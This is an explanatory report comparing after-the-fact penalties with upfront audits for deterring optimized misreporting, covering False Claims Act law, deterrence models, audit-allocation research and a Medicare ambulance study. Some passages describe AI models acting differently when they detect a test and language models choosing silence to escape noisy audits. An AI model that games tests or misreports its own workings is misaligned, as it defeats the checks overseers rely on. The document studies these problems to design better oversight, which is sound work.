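# Late penalties or upfront audits: what deters firms from building AI systems that misreport

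## Misreporting by optimized systems, and the two ways to police it

Medicare, the US government's health insurance program for people aged 65 and over and some disabled people, pays private insurers a monthly sum for each member. It pays more for members whose recorded diagnoses predict higher costs, a practice called risk adjustment. Suppose an insurer buys software that searches medical records for unreported diagnoses, and pays the vendor for each one it finds. The vendor loses money when the software misses a diagnosis, but not when it reports a wrong one, unless somebody checks. If engineers tune the software to maximize these payments, it will report many diagnoses, including diseases the patients do not have, even if nobody at either company decides to lie about a particular patient.

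Misreporting means giving a payer, regulator, tester or the public false or misleading information that affects money or permission. The software in the example produces *optimized misreporting*, which is misreporting by a system that someone built or tuned to maximize payment, approval or a test score instead of accuracy. The term applies whether or not anyone intended each false report. In medical billing, the result is usually upcoding, which means recording more diagnoses or services, or more serious ones, than the facts support.

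Governments can respond in two ways. They can punish the firm afterwards with a fine, damages, a settlement or prison (an after-the-fact penalty), hoping the threat changes what firms build. Or they can require a claim to pass a check before payment, or a product to pass one before sale (an upfront audit). Companies that develop AI now face some of each. Most of the measured evidence on which works better comes from older industries, in areas such as ambulance billing, hospital claims, diesel cars and factory emissions.

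The billing example is realistic. *False Claims Act Enforcement Risks for Companies Using AI* (2026), by the law firm O'Melveny, cites a whistleblower's case against Sutter Health, a Californian hospital group, over the use of data mining to push doctors to find and renew especially high-paying diagnosis codes. Human coders sent the reminders in that case, but AI can now write them. In February 2026 the health department's inspector general listed AI-generated prompts to doctors among potentially abusive practices. Vendors also promote billing tools using a measure that has little to do with accuracy. McGuireWoods, another law firm, notes that some advertise "clean" claim rates above 98%, though a clean claim is merely one the payer accepted without correction.

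### Three forms

In the billing case, the system itself writes the false reports. An auditor with access to patients' charts can catch this by checking a sample of reports against them.

Other systems behave differently under test. Volkswagen's diesel cars and eClinicalWorks's medical records software both contained code written to pass a certification test. The tester measures correctly, but the behavior it measures stops when the test ends. This can happen with AI models without anyone writing such code, because a model may detect that it is probably being tested (evaluation awareness) and change its behavior. Rechecking the test results won't reveal the problem, so the tester has to disguise the test or observe the system in ordinary use.

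Finally, a developer can misstate what its system does or how safe it is, whether in a sales document, a certification or a safety report. The system itself may be working as built. O'Melveny lists two early American examples, neither a False Claims Act case: a $1 million order against a marketer who claimed that an AI product could make websites meet accessibility guidelines, and charges against two investment advisers over false statements about their use of AI. An outsider usually needs the developer's internal results, or an employee willing to disclose them, to catch such misstatements.

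### One choice, many reports

A dishonest billing clerk has to cheat again on every claim, and each claim is another chance to get caught or reconsider. With software, the decision comes earlier, when someone picks the reward, the default setting or the confidence level at which the program suggests a diagnosis. The program then applies that choice to every record it reads. McGuireWoods warns that an error that was once isolated can recur across thousands of claims, and in a large health plan the number may reach millions.

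To deter, a penalty must therefore influence the designer at that early stage, before any false report exists. But the penalty arrives years later (twelve years after the first whistleblower's complaint, in the case of the insurer Kaiser Permanente), and investigators must trace the false reports back to the choice that produced them. By then the people who made the choice may have changed jobs, and the firm has had the use of the money. How much delay weakens a threat is a question for the formal theory of deterrence. Repetition does help investigators, because the same error in thousands of claims forms a detectable pattern in the data, whereas they might miss a clerk's occasional cheating.

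### How a False Claims Act case works

The main American penalty for this conduct comes from the False Claims Act (FCA), an 1863 law that Congress greatly strengthened in 1986. It applies to anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for federal money or causes someone else to submit one. A software vendor that never deals with the government can therefore still be liable, O'Melveny argues, if it knows that its customers' claims must meet government requirements and its product makes those claims false.

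The plaintiff must prove that the claim was false and that the defendant knew it. Under the U.S. Code (2010), knowledge includes actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance of the truth, and reckless disregard of it, and the plaintiff does not have to prove a specific intent to defraud. The falsehood must also be material, which PolicyRisk, a legal reference site, summarizes as something that could influence payment. A diagnosis that raises the payment is plainly material, while a misspelled street name usually would not be.

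A losing defendant owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim of about $14,308 to $28,619, according to PolicyRisk's figures for 2025. These penalties can far exceed the damages when an automated system repeats a small error across many claims. If a program adds $50 to each of 10,000 claims, the government loses $500,000 and triple damages come to $1.5 million, but the penalties are at least $143 million. It is uncertain whether courts will let such sums stand. Morrison Foerster's *True Facts About False Claims* (2026) reports that Janssen, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, is appealing a $1.64 billion verdict, the largest a jury has ever returned under the Act, partly on the ground that the penalties violate the constitutional ban on excessive fines.

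The Justice Department can open a case itself, but most of the money comes from suits that private whistleblowers file in the government's name. Lawyers call these *qui tam* suits and the whistleblower a relator. Under the U.S. Code, the relator files the complaint in secret ("under seal") and gives the government substantially all the material evidence. The seal lasts at least 60 days, judges can extend it for good cause, and the defendant does not receive the complaint until the court orders it. During that time the government investigates and decides whether to join. It runs the case if it joins, and the relator may continue alone if it declines.

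Even then the government keeps a good deal of control. It can settle over the relator's objection if a judge finds the terms fair, and it can have the suit dismissed, including one it earlier declined to join. Brook Jackson sued in January 2021 over the conduct of Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine trials. The government declined to join, but later intervened and got the suit dismissed. Judge Willett (2026), in *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group*, upheld the dismissal in November 2026, nearly six years after the complaint.

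A successful relator receives 15 to 25% of the proceeds if the government joined the suit and 25 to 30% if it did not. The Act also protects employees against retaliation, with reinstatement and double back pay. However, a court may cut the share of a relator who "planned and initiated" the violation, and a relator convicted for taking part gets nothing. These limits could matter for engineers, because the person who best understands why a system overreports may well be its designer, who has the least to gain from a suit.

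A constitutional challenge threatens all private suits under the Act. Clarissa Zafirov, a doctor, sued her employer and others for misrepresenting patients' conditions to Medicare, according to the Constitutional Accountability Center's *United States ex rel. Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates*. A federal judge in Florida dismissed the case, reasoning that relators wield government power without a proper appointment. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed the dismissal on September 1, 2026, but left two other constitutional objections for the lower court to consider. Morrison Foerster expects the issue to reach the Supreme Court.

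### Knowledge when no person chose the false output

A program has no beliefs in the legal sense, and the people involved with it may never have seen the false report it produced. It is therefore unclear whose knowledge counts and what they must have known.

The Supreme Court answered part of this in *United States ex rel. Schutte v. Supervalu Inc* (2023). Two pharmacy chains, SuperValu and Safeway, had offered customers discount programs while reporting their higher retail prices to Medicare and Medicaid as their "usual and customary" charges. The whistleblowers who sued had evidence that the companies believed they should report the discounted prices and tried to keep regulators from finding out. A lower court ruled for the companies anyway, because a reasonable person could have read the ambiguous phrase their way. The justices unanimously rejected that reasoning and held that liability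 depends on what the defendant believed when it submitted the claims. A reading that lawyers come up with afterwards is no defense if the company believed otherwise at the time.

For a firm with billing software, this puts the focus on what its people believed about the software. If managers keep submitting the software's suggested diagnoses after an internal audit finds that a third have no support in the charts, they know that many of their claims are false, even if they cannot say which. If they suspect a problem and cancel the audit to avoid finding out, that looks like deliberate ignorance, which the Court described as being aware of a substantial risk and avoiding the steps that would confirm it. If they lower the program's confidence threshold to raise revenue, aware that errors will probably multiply and that there is no good reason to take that risk, they come close to the Court's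 description of reckless disregard.

As McGuireWoods notes, automation "relocates decision-making rather than eliminating it". The relevant decisions become how to set up the program, who reviews its output and what to do about its warnings. These decisions leave better evidence than a clerk's would, because billing systems commonly store confidence scores, overrides and exception reports, and relators tend to be insiders who can read them.

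The Court, however, described reckless defendants as people who are "conscious" of the risk. Crowell & Moring's *High Court Opens Up Uncertainty on FCA Recklessness* notes that it did not resolve the case of a defendant who overlooks a risk so obvious that anyone should have seen it. WilmerHale's *Supreme Court Holds That False Claims Act Requires Subjective Inquiry* (2023) suggests that the wording may help defendants. A developer that rewards a model for payment and never thinks to measure accuracy might be such a defendant. If so, the law gives a careless firm some reason to stay careless, since an accuracy test creates the record that would prove knowledge. Deliberate ignorance covers a firm that avoids the test because it suspects a problem, but it is harder to apply to one that never suspected anything.

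Blame can also fall on people who didn't design the system. Many vendor contracts make the customer solely responsible for compliance, and some require the customer to cover the vendor's losses. McGuireWoods expects the government to hold health care providers responsible whatever the contract says, and to treat such clauses as proof that the provider had notice of the software's limits. That may make buyers more careful, but it does less to deter the vendor's engineer who chose the reward, unless a court accepts the argument that the vendor caused the false claims. Nearly all of this is prediction by law firms that sell compliance advice. Snell & Wilmer's *When the Algorithm Cuts Both Ways* (2026) still refers to "emerging theories" of liability for AI, though it states firmly that AI does not change the knowledge standard.

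The biggest limit for AI developers more broadly is that the Act protects only federal money. A developer could face a suit under the Act for exaggerating the accuracy of a model it sells to a federal agency. But if it misleads the public about a safety test and no federal payment is involved, it has made no claim under the Act, however serious the falsehood.

### What the Act brings in

The Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025* reported the highest annual total in the Act's history, for the year ending in September 2025. Whistleblowers filed a record 1,297 new qui tam suits, up from 980 the year before, and the government opened 401 matters of its own. Health care accounted for more than $5.7 billion, or 83% of the money. The department's *Fraud Statistics* lists only 458 of the new qui tam suits, about 35%, as health care cases.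 Qui tam suits produced $5.34 billion of the total, including $2.29 billion in cases the government had declined to join.

The record total for 2025 greatly overstates what the government has collected, because about $2.8 billion of it came from three verdicts that are still on appeal, according to Jones Day's *False Claims Act Recoveries Reach Record $6.8 Billion in Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance*, from the Anti-Fraud Coalition, a group that favors whistleblower suits, makes the same point about the Janssen verdict. The department's table also reflects the uncollected money, because relators get their share only as the government collects. In declined cases, relators received about 28% of recoveries in 2024, which is within the legal range, but only about 2% in 2025. Without the three verdicts, the 2025 total would be roughly $4.1 billion, still more than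 the $3.1 billion of 2024.

None of these figures measures deterrence. Recoveries can rise because enforcement improved, fraud grew, or a few juries returned very large verdicts, and they would be zero if the law deterred all fraud.

### Checks in order of timing

Penalties and audits are easiest to compare by when the check happens and what sets it off.

| Timing | What sets off the check | Examples | What the firm has gained by then |
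|---|---|---|---|
| Before payment or release | The claim or product itself; each one must pass | Prior authorization of a medical service; a certification test | Nothing yet |
| Routine, often after payment or release | A schedule or a random draw | Medicare's audits of hospitals and insurers | Payment or sales, usually for a year or more |
| After a complaint or other suspicion | A whistleblower, or an odd pattern in the data | A False Claims Act suit | Payment or sales, often for many years |

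Medicare officials have long called the bottom row of the table "pay-and-chase", and say they want to rely more on the rows above it. When prosecutors announced charges against 455 people in June 2026, the head of the agency that runs Medicare said it was "done playing catch-up", according to Snell & Wilmer, and the agency said it had suspended 1,079 providers. Such suspensions can stop money before it is paid out, but they depend on suspicion. Unlike prior authorization, they leave firms that look honest unexamined.

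Data analysis is also shortening the wait in the bottom row. In a $67 million scheme to bill Illinois for behavioral health services, investigators opened a case within five days of the analysis and arrested the defendant within seven months. But nobody had provided those services. An inflated diagnosis is harder to catch because the patient and the visit are real, and someone with medical training has to read the chart to see that the patient doesn't have the disease.

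Checking earlier is not necessarily better, because upfront audits impose costs and delays on honest firms too, and firms can design software to behave well only during the test. A certifier may see only how a product behaves on the day of the test, while a lawyer in a False Claims Act suit can demand years of emails, override logs and design documents. But routine audits do not need a whistleblower, and designers can estimate the odds of an audit when they choose what the system will maximize.

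## When a late penalty should deter, in theory and across studies

The economist Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, treated lawbreaking as an ordinary economic choice. People offend when they expect to do better that way than by spending their time and money on something else. For a firm that cares only about its average profit, misreporting pays if

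G > p × F

where G is the gain, p is the probability of a penalty and F is its size.

Since only the product of p and F matters here, a government can halve its chance of catching offenders and make up for it by doubling the fine. Becker showed that this is also cheaper, at least when offenders are indifferent to risk, because investigators and courts cost money, whereas a fine only transfers it. In the extreme, this implies that the government should catch hardly anyone and impose enormous fines. Triple damages under the False Claims Act are a mild version of this approach, and they deter if the government catches at least a third of misreporting, provided that the penalty comes at once and the firm can pay it.

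In practice the penalty comes late, and some firms can't pay. A penalty due in t years weighs less than one due today, because the firm can invest the money in the meantime. If it earns a return of r a year, the penalty costs it only F / (1 + r)^t in today's money. The firm's assets, A, also put a ceiling on what it can pay (limited liability). With both changes, misreporting pays if

G > p × min(F, A) / (1 + r)^t

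where min(F, A) is the smaller of the penalty and the assets.

### A worked example

Suppose an insurer could tune its diagnosis software to bring in an extra $100 million it isn't owed. There is a 30% chance that the government proves this, in which case the insurer pays triple damages of $300 million. The insurer can earn 10% a year on its money. These numbers are invented, and they leave out legal costs, lost reputation and the Act's separate penalty for each claim, all of which would strengthen the deterrent.

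| Delay before the penalty | Value today of $300 million | Expected penalty at a 30% chance | Detection chance needed to deter | Audit detection chance needed, if a lawsuit may follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $273 million | $82 million | 37% | 10% |
| 5 years | $186 million | $56 million | 54% | 20% |
| 12 years | $96 million | $29 million | More than 100% | 29% |

Deterrence fails in every row because the expected penalty is below $100 million. With a one-year delay, slightly better detection would fix this. With a twelve-year delay, as in the Kaiser case, even an insurer that knew the government would catch it would come out ahead, because a $300 million penalty paid in twelve years costs it only $96 million today.

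The last column adds a routine audit one year after payment, which also leads to triple damages if it finds the misreporting. If it finds nothing, the 30% chance of a later lawsuit remains. An audit that catches 29% of such schemes is then enough to deter the insurer, even if lawsuits take twelve years. But no audit rate would work if the insurer only had to repay the $100 million with no added penalty, because at worst it would return the money after a year's free use.

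The twelve-year result depends heavily on the discount rate. At 3% a year instead of 10%, a detection chance of about 48% would deter the insurer without any audit. A law could cancel the effect of delay by adding interest to the penalty at the rate the firm earns. Even then, the expected penalty would be too low, because a 30% chance of triple damages comes to only $90 million.

Charging interest on a late penalty does not help deter a firm that cannot pay it. Suppose a software vendor with assets of $120 million has the same opportunity. If the penalty comes after one year, the most the vendor can lose is worth $109 million today, so the government would have to catch it 92% of the time to deter it. If the penalty comes after five years, the most it can lose is worth $75 million today, and even certain detection would not deter it. Raising damages to ten times the government's loss would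 not help, because the vendor cannot lose more than its assets.

A late penalty deters the manager who makes the choice even less than it deters the firm. A manager with a 15% chance of leaving in any year has a 44% chance of still being there in five years and a 14% chance in twelve. If managers can't be penalized after leaving and discount the future at 10% a year, each dollar of penalty in five years counts as 28 cents, and each dollar in twelve years as less than 5 cents. The bonus for hitting this year's revenue target counts in full. Firms can narrow the gap by holding back bonuses for several years, and prosecutors can narrow it by charging individuals.

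Legal scholars disagree about how far short-sightedness undermines late penalties. The law professor Brian Galle argues that offenders may be unable to pay such penalties and that they think too little about the future. *In Praise of Some Ex Post Regulation* (2016), a reply to Galle, finds short-sightedness less damaging than he does and is more guarded about inability to pay. It also denies that scholars have reached a consensus on whether late penalties or early rules are generally more efficient.

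### Choosing between lawsuits and rules

Becker's formula shows when a threatened penalty is too weak to deter, but a weak threat may still be better than a clumsy rule. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compared lawsuits after an accident with safety regulation before it on four considerations: how much authorities and firms each know about the risk, whether a firm could pay for the harm it does, whether it might avoid being sued, and what each system costs to run.

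He had modeled the effects of the first three mathematically the year before, in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983). Each firm in the model chooses how much to spend on care by weighing the cost against the damages it expects to pay. Those expected damages are the harm it might do, capped at its assets, times the chance of a suit. So a firm that could do $100 million of harm, has $50 million in assets and faces a 30% chance of a suit will take only as much care as a harm of $15 million would justify.

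The regulator in the model can make every firm comply but can't tell how dangerous each one is. It therefore sets a single standard that suits the average firm, which is too strict for safe firms and too lax for dangerous ones. Regulation works better than liability if firms are very similar, lawsuits are rare or firms have few assets. Otherwise liability works better.

The case for liability is stronger when a firm knows more about its own risk than the regulator does. The developer of an AI system knows what it rewarded the system for, where it set the thresholds and perhaps how often the output is wrong, and a regulator usually knows none of this. But firms in Shavell's basic model know their own risk exactly, and a developer that never measured accuracy does not. Shavell extended the model to a similar case, in which firms underestimate a danger that the regulator can see. They then take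 too little care under liability, and regulation can correct the mistake. Medicare, for example, receives claims from many insurers, so it may notice that one company's program finds a disease twice as often as everyone else's before that company realizes anything is wrong.

Firms in the industry differ in how large a penalty they could pay. A national insurer could probably pay $300 million, but a start-up that sells it software probably couldn't. Shavell pointed out that even a large firm's potential harm can exceed its assets. For AI developers, this matters most when the false report concerns safety, because a dangerous system could do far more harm than the developer gained by misreporting.

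Shavell expected firms to escape suit where harm is hard to trace or thinly spread. Inflated diagnoses meet both conditions, because the patient may never learn about the extra code and the cost falls on taxpayers in tiny amounts. The False Claims Act's rewards raise the chance of a suit, but only where federal money is involved.

Running costs usually favor liability, because courts spend nothing on firms that do no harm, while upfront audits cost money for every firm, including honest ones. That advantage may be smaller for software, because reviewing a million diagnoses one by one is expensive, while a regulator could examine the reward and thresholds behind them once. Each major update would need another review, which would reduce the saving.

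So liability alone is most promising against a solvent insurer whose employees understand the system and can sue, and least promising against a small vendor or against a developer whose claims no outsider can test.

### Using both

Shavell concluded that combining regulation with liability is usually best. Every firm must meet a minimum standard, and the threat of damages leads the more dangerous firms to exceed it. The regulator can then set the minimum lower than it would without lawsuits, which spares the safest firms some needless expense. If suits are rare enough, or firms' assets small enough, liability adds nothing and the regulator should set the standard as though liability did not exist.

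Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, also recommended a combination, but for another reason. They assumed that firms don't know how much care a court will demand, and set aside bankruptcy and the chance of escaping suit. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays for an accident only if it took less care than the court demands.

In the 1987 working paper by Kolstad and colleagues, the firm chooses its level of care, x, to minimize C(x) + A(x) × R(x). C is the cost of care, A is the expected cost of accidents, and R is the probability that a court will find the firm's care inadequate. Extra care therefore saves the firm money by reducing both the expected cost of accidents and the chance that the firm has to pay for those that still happen.

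The second saving can make firms either too careful or too careless. Suppose courts tolerate some rate of false diagnoses. If a firm is sure that the limit lies between 4.9% and 5.1%, it can avoid all liability by cutting its error rate to 4.8%. The last small cut costs little compared with the liability it avoids, so the firm will probably take slightly more care than it should. If the limit could lie anywhere from 1% to 15%, cutting the error rate by a fraction of a point hardly changes the firm's chance of losing in court, so it may take too little care.

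In this model, an upfront standard helps when firms would otherwise take too little care, which happens if the legal uncertainty is large, if extra care is expensive, or if firms expect courts to be more lenient than they should. When firms are already too careful, an upfront standard makes matters worse. Where it helps, the regulator should set it below the ideal level of care, because the threat of a lawsuit will bring firms up to that level.

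The law on misreporting by AI systems seems to fit the model's case of large uncertainty, since courts have not settled what a developer must have known to be liable. The fit is only approximate, because extra care always reduces a firm's legal risk in the model, while under the False Claims Act a firm can sometimes reduce that risk by learning less.

People may also react to uncertainty differently from the firms in the model, which care only about average costs. *Ambiguity and regulation* (2017) finds that managers who dislike uncertainty spend more on precaution when liability becomes harder to predict, sometimes more than is good for society. On that view, whether legal uncertainty justifies upfront rules depends on managers' attitudes to uncertainty, how much uncertainty there is and the size of the expected liability.

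Shavell assumes that firms comply with the upfront standard, as do Kolstad and his co-authors. A firm whose software behaves well only during the test appears to comply but doesn't. The regulator then pays for the audit and gets little of the care that the models predict, so deterrence has to depend more on the threat of a later penalty.

### What studies of companies have found

In Becker's formula, a 10% rise in the chance of a penalty deters exactly as much as a 10% rise in its size. Becker reported that people with experience of the courts generally believe the chance matters more. Early studies by Smigel and Ehrlich of seven felonies, using data from American states, also usually found that crime fell more with the chance of conviction than with the severity of punishment. Becker took this to mean that criminals like risk.

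A simpler explanation applies to companies. Once a fine exceeds a firm's assets, raising it further doesn't increase the expected penalty, but better detection still does. But comparisons between states are weak evidence of cause, since police who face less crime may solve more of it. They also concern offenses like burglary and robbery, so the findings may not apply to firms with compliance departments.

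Research on companies has produced more mixed results. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) combined 80 estimates from 58 studies of corporate crime. It sorted the measures into laws, punitive sanctions, regulatory policy (such as inspections) and mixtures of these. Among measures used alone, only regulatory policy had a statistically significant deterrent effect on companies, and not in every type of study. Mixtures had a consistent deterrent effect on both companies and individuals. The paper recommended regular inspections with some cooperation or education, backed by other tools.

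That seems to favor routine audits over late penalties, but the same team had found different results two years earlier. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) had enough data to calculate average effects for 19 of 40 possible combinations of measure, target and study design. Most of these effects were in the direction of deterrence but not statistically significant, and a few were in the opposite direction. Regulatory policy had a consistent effect only on individuals, while the results for companies were contradictory and none was significant.

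It is also worrying that Simpson and colleagues found treatment effects mainly in studies without an experimental design or statistical controls, and stronger effects in older work. Some of the evidence comes from surveys that ask people what they would do in an imagined situation. In its online map of research reviews, 3ie, a nonprofit that promotes impact evaluation, assigns high confidence to the review by Simpson and colleagues but low confidence to the one by Schell-Busey and colleagues, which reported the more encouraging result.

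A lack of significant effects does not prove that punishment fails, because corporate crime covers everything from price-fixing to a missing safety notice, and an average over such different offenses could hide a strong effect on one of them. The four categories in the 2016 review do not separate quick penalties from slow ones, and Becker's equations have no term for delay. The discounting in the worked example is therefore a prediction about how firms behave, and these reviews contain no measurements that test it.

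The evidence on the chance of detection is better. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) used the collapse of Arthur Andersen, one of the largest American accounting firms, after the Enron scandal. Andersen's clients all had to find new auditors, and regulators, investors and journalists were watching them closely. If these companies were no more dishonest than others, the extra fraud found among them indicates how much goes undetected elsewhere.

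According to the University of Toronto's *Two out of three corporate frauds go undetected, research finds*, the former Andersen clients had three times as much detected fraud as other companies. From this, Dyck and colleagues inferred that only about a third of corporate fraud is normally detected, and that about 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year. The detection rate varies with the definition of fraud, from 29% for securities fraud that auditors find to 52% for cases that end in accounting enforcement by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator.

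All of these rates are probably too high, because even close scrutiny misses some fraud. They could instead be too low if Andersen's clients were more prone to fraud than average to begin with, though the results held up after checks for differences such as industry and region. A detection rate of one third is just enough for triple damages to deter, if every detected fraud leads to the full penalty at once. Any delay, or any settlement for less than triple damages, makes misreporting the more profitable choice.

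*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examined all reported fraud cases at large American companies from 1996 to 2004 to see who detected the fraud. Employees, journalists and industry regulators played important parts. Detection did not depend on investors, the SEC or auditors, though one might expect it to. People were more likely to come forward if they had access to information or stood to receive a reward.

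This supports the design of the False Claims Act, which pays insiders who report fraud. How far the one-third figure applies to AI developers is much less clear, because securities fraud at a large public company eventually shows up in accounts that many outsiders read. When a report about a model's safety tests is misleading, the few people who ran the tests may be the only ones who can tell.

### Spending a limited audit budget

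If an auditor can't check everything, it has to choose what to check, and a firm that understands the selection rule will adapt to it. Several models from 2026 address this problem.

*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) models an agency that pays people according to what they report about themselves and announces in advance how often it will audit each type of report. The expected value of a false report is the payment for it minus the chance of an audit times the penalty. Liars will all choose whichever report has the highest expected value, so the agency gains little by auditing one type heavily and neglecting another. The solution is to set audit rates that make the tempting false reports about equally unrewarding.

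Suppose Medicare pays an insurer $1,000, $1,500 or $3,000 a month for a member, depending on the diagnoses, and the penalty for a false report is three times the whole payment. Medicare need not audit the $1,000 reports, since nobody gains from a false one. To stop the insurer from moving a $1,000 member into a higher category, it must audit just over 11% of the $1,500 reports and just over 22% of the $3,000 reports. A flat rate of 15% would audit the $1,500 reports more than necessary and still leave a false $3,000 report worth $1,650 on average, more than the $1,000 from an honest one.

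Das and colleagues also found that an auditor gains nothing by waiting to see the reports before setting the rates. That result assumes, among other things, that each reporter is too small to affect the overall pattern. An insurer that runs one program over a large share of all members can affect it, so an auditor who watches for sudden shifts in that insurer's reports might still do better. The model also assumes that an audit always exposes a lie, which is optimistic for disputed diagnoses.

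Auditing the most valuable claims makes sense when lying means claiming too much, but it can backfire when lying means leaving something out. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that report how strongly each part of an input influenced their answer. In a question about which of two candidates will get a job, for example, the parts might include race, experience and lateness. The auditor checks a part by changing it several times and measuring how often the answer changes, then penalizes the model by the squared difference between the influence it reported and the influence measured.

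Each check costs money, so an auditor might concentrate on the parts reported as important. But the checks are noisy. Suppose changing one part would alter the answer half the time, and the auditor tries three changes. Even an honest report of 0.5 then incurs an average penalty of about 0.08, because the share of changed answers in three tries can never be exactly one half. If the chance of a check is proportional to the reported importance, a model that reports zero for everything is never checked or penalized, so it fares better than an honest model.

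Giving the model a bonus for each reported part that the auditor checks creates the opposite problem, because the model can then gain by exaggerating parts that had no influence. Zhang and colleagues instead recommend giving every part some chance of being checked, whatever the model reports. If the auditor picks parts at random in the example above, a report of zero incurs an average penalty of about 0.33 when checked, four times what the model loses by reporting honestly. The auditor can still use the reports to choose some of its checks, as long as the random share is large enough to outweigh the noise.

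The researchers tested this on five commercial language models. When they spelled out the payoffs, the models switched almost every time between honest reporting and silence as the audit rule changed. This shows that the models can follow a stated incentive, but not that a model or a company would discover the same strategy unprompted.

Still, the argument extends easily to companies. If a regulator investigates only the safety incidents that developers disclose, the developer that discloses least gets the least scrutiny, so the regulator also needs to inspect some developers that have reported nothing. A billing auditor, by contrast, can concentrate on expensive claims, because an insurer that doesn't report a diagnosis also gives up the payment for it.

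Another way to discourage silence is to refuse approval without evidence. In *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, Bańka and Chudziak (2026) simulated a trading firm in which one AI agent proposed trades and another, the risk manager, approved or rejected them. Both ran on GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model. In borderline cases the risk manager rejected proposals without specific, checkable claims, and sometimes audited a random selection of the claims it received. Few bad trades got through, however often it audited. This suggests that the demand for checkable claims mattered more than the number of audits, at least in a simulation with simple, clearly defined limits.

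Their model also shows that upfront audits deter poorly when a proposer who is caught loses nothing. A proposer gains V if a false proposal succeeds and loses L if the auditor catches it. Leaving aside the cost of preparing proposals, lying stops being profitable when the chance of detection reaches V / (V + L). With a gain of $100 million and a loss of $200 million, the required chance is one third, the same as for immediate triple damages. If the auditor merely rejects false claims, L is zero and the required chance is 100%.

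An insurer whose software submits doubtful diagnoses for approval would then have little reason to stop, since each rejection costs it nothing and some of the claims will get through. Upfront rejection still saves public money, whether or not it deters anyone. A check that stops 90% of false claims cuts a $100 million loss to $10 million. Economists have weighed that benefit against the burden on honest patients and providers in a model calibrated to Medicare's ambulance rides.

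## Dialysis ambulances: lawsuits and prior approval compared

People whose kidneys have failed usually go to a clinic three times a week for dialysis, in which a machine cleans their blood for three or four hours. Medicare pays for an ambulance to take them only if any other transport would endanger their health. A patient who can't get out of bed, walk or sit in a wheelchair qualifies, but one who could safely ride in a car doesn't, even if no car is available. For years, many ambulance companies billed Medicare for driving patients who didn't qualify.

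*Ambulance Taxis* (Eliason, League and colleagues, 2025) uses this fraud to compare lawsuits with prior authorization, which requires companies to get approval before Medicare will pay. The government tried both on the same kind of company, in different places and at different times. The researchers believe theirs is the first large-scale study to compare the two.

### The fraud and the two responses

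Medicare's base rate for dialysis ambulance rides is about $272, plus $8.76 a mile. A patient who rides both ways to 12 sessions a month brings in about $6,500 a month before mileage. Patients who don't need an ambulance also require little medical work from the crew. Some companies paid patients to ride, gave them bonuses for recruiting others, and hid or altered records. From 2003 to 2014, the number of rides more than tripled, while the number of patients with kidney failure grew by 54%. Medicare spent $7.7 billion on 37.5 million rides, including legitimate ones, between 2003 and 2017.

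In an interview for Moist's *Ambulance Taxis* (2026), a university article that shares the study's title, the economist Riley League described the typical offender as a low-budget operation with "one mastermind and a few people who drive the ambulances". The rides usually took place, but the firms falsely claimed that the patients needed an ambulance, so an auditor who checked only that one had turned up would have found nothing wrong.

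Eliason and colleagues used press releases and court records to identify 69 lawsuits over these rides, in 26 of the country's 94 federal court districts. Of these, 43 were criminal cases, which can end in prison, and 26 were civil cases, which can end in triple damages under the False Claims Act. The government won virtually every case, according to an article from the University of Utah's David Eccles School of Business, so losing in court does not explain any weakness in the lawsuits.

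Prior authorization began in New Jersey, Pennsylvania and South Carolina in December 2014. It expanded to five more states and Washington, DC, in January 2016, and to the rest of the country between December 2021 and August 2022. According to *Repetitive, Scheduled Non-Emergent Ambulance Transport Prior Authorization Model* (2026), a fact sheet from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, the ambulance company submits a statement signed by the patient's doctor and supporting medical records. The records must come from the patient's clinician, not from the ambulance company. A Medicare contractor replies within seven days, and one approval can cover 40 round trips over 60 days.

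Ambulance companies already had to keep all this paperwork, and the prior approval rule only requires them to send it earlier. They can resubmit a rejected request as often as they like. They can also skip prior approval, but the contractor then reviews their claims before paying. The first three round trips are exempt.

### Separating the effect from the trend

Spending on repetitive ambulance rides in the first three states fell 70%, from $56 million in the first quarter of 2014 to $17 million in the first quarter of 2015, just after the rule began. The spending figures come from CMS's *Medicare Prior Authorization Model for Repetitive, Scheduled Non-Emergent Ambulance Transports Status Update* (2020) and cover all such rides, not only those to dialysis. Part of the drop might have happened without the rule. In states without it, spending fell about 1%, from $114 million to $113 million.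 Subtracting that 1% from the 70% gives an estimated effect of 69 percentage points.

Economists call this method difference-in-differences. Subtracting the change in states without the rule matters more over longer periods. By the end of 2017, spending in those states had fallen 18% from its level in early 2014, so a simple before-and-after comparison would attribute to the rule a decline that also happened without it. CMS's estimate of $918 million in savings over about five years has this flaw.

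Eliason and his co-authors applied the method to dialysis rides in each district each month, from two years before each change to two years after it. For lawsuits, they compared rides in a district after its first criminal or civil case with rides over the same months in districts without one.

The method assumes that, without the lawsuit or the rule, all the districts would have followed the same trend. This assumption is more plausible for the rule, which started on a fixed date across whole states, than for lawsuits, because prosecutors decide where to sue. If they sue where fraud is growing fastest, its continued growth will hide some of the lawsuit's effect. The researchers checked for this, for example by comparing districts that had many rides before the lawsuit with districts that had few, and found little evidence of it.

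### What changed

The table gives the estimated changes over the two years after each measure began, from Eliason and colleagues.

| | Prior authorization | First criminal case | First civil case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare payments for the rides | −68% | −19% (weak evidence) | −4% (not significant) |
| Number of rides | −60% | −24% | +3% (not significant) |
| Companies providing them | −25% | −4% (not significant) | +1% (not significant) |

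The paper's introduction gives 68% for the fall in rides as well, but its estimate for the number of rides implies a fall of about 60%. The effect was immediate and lasting.

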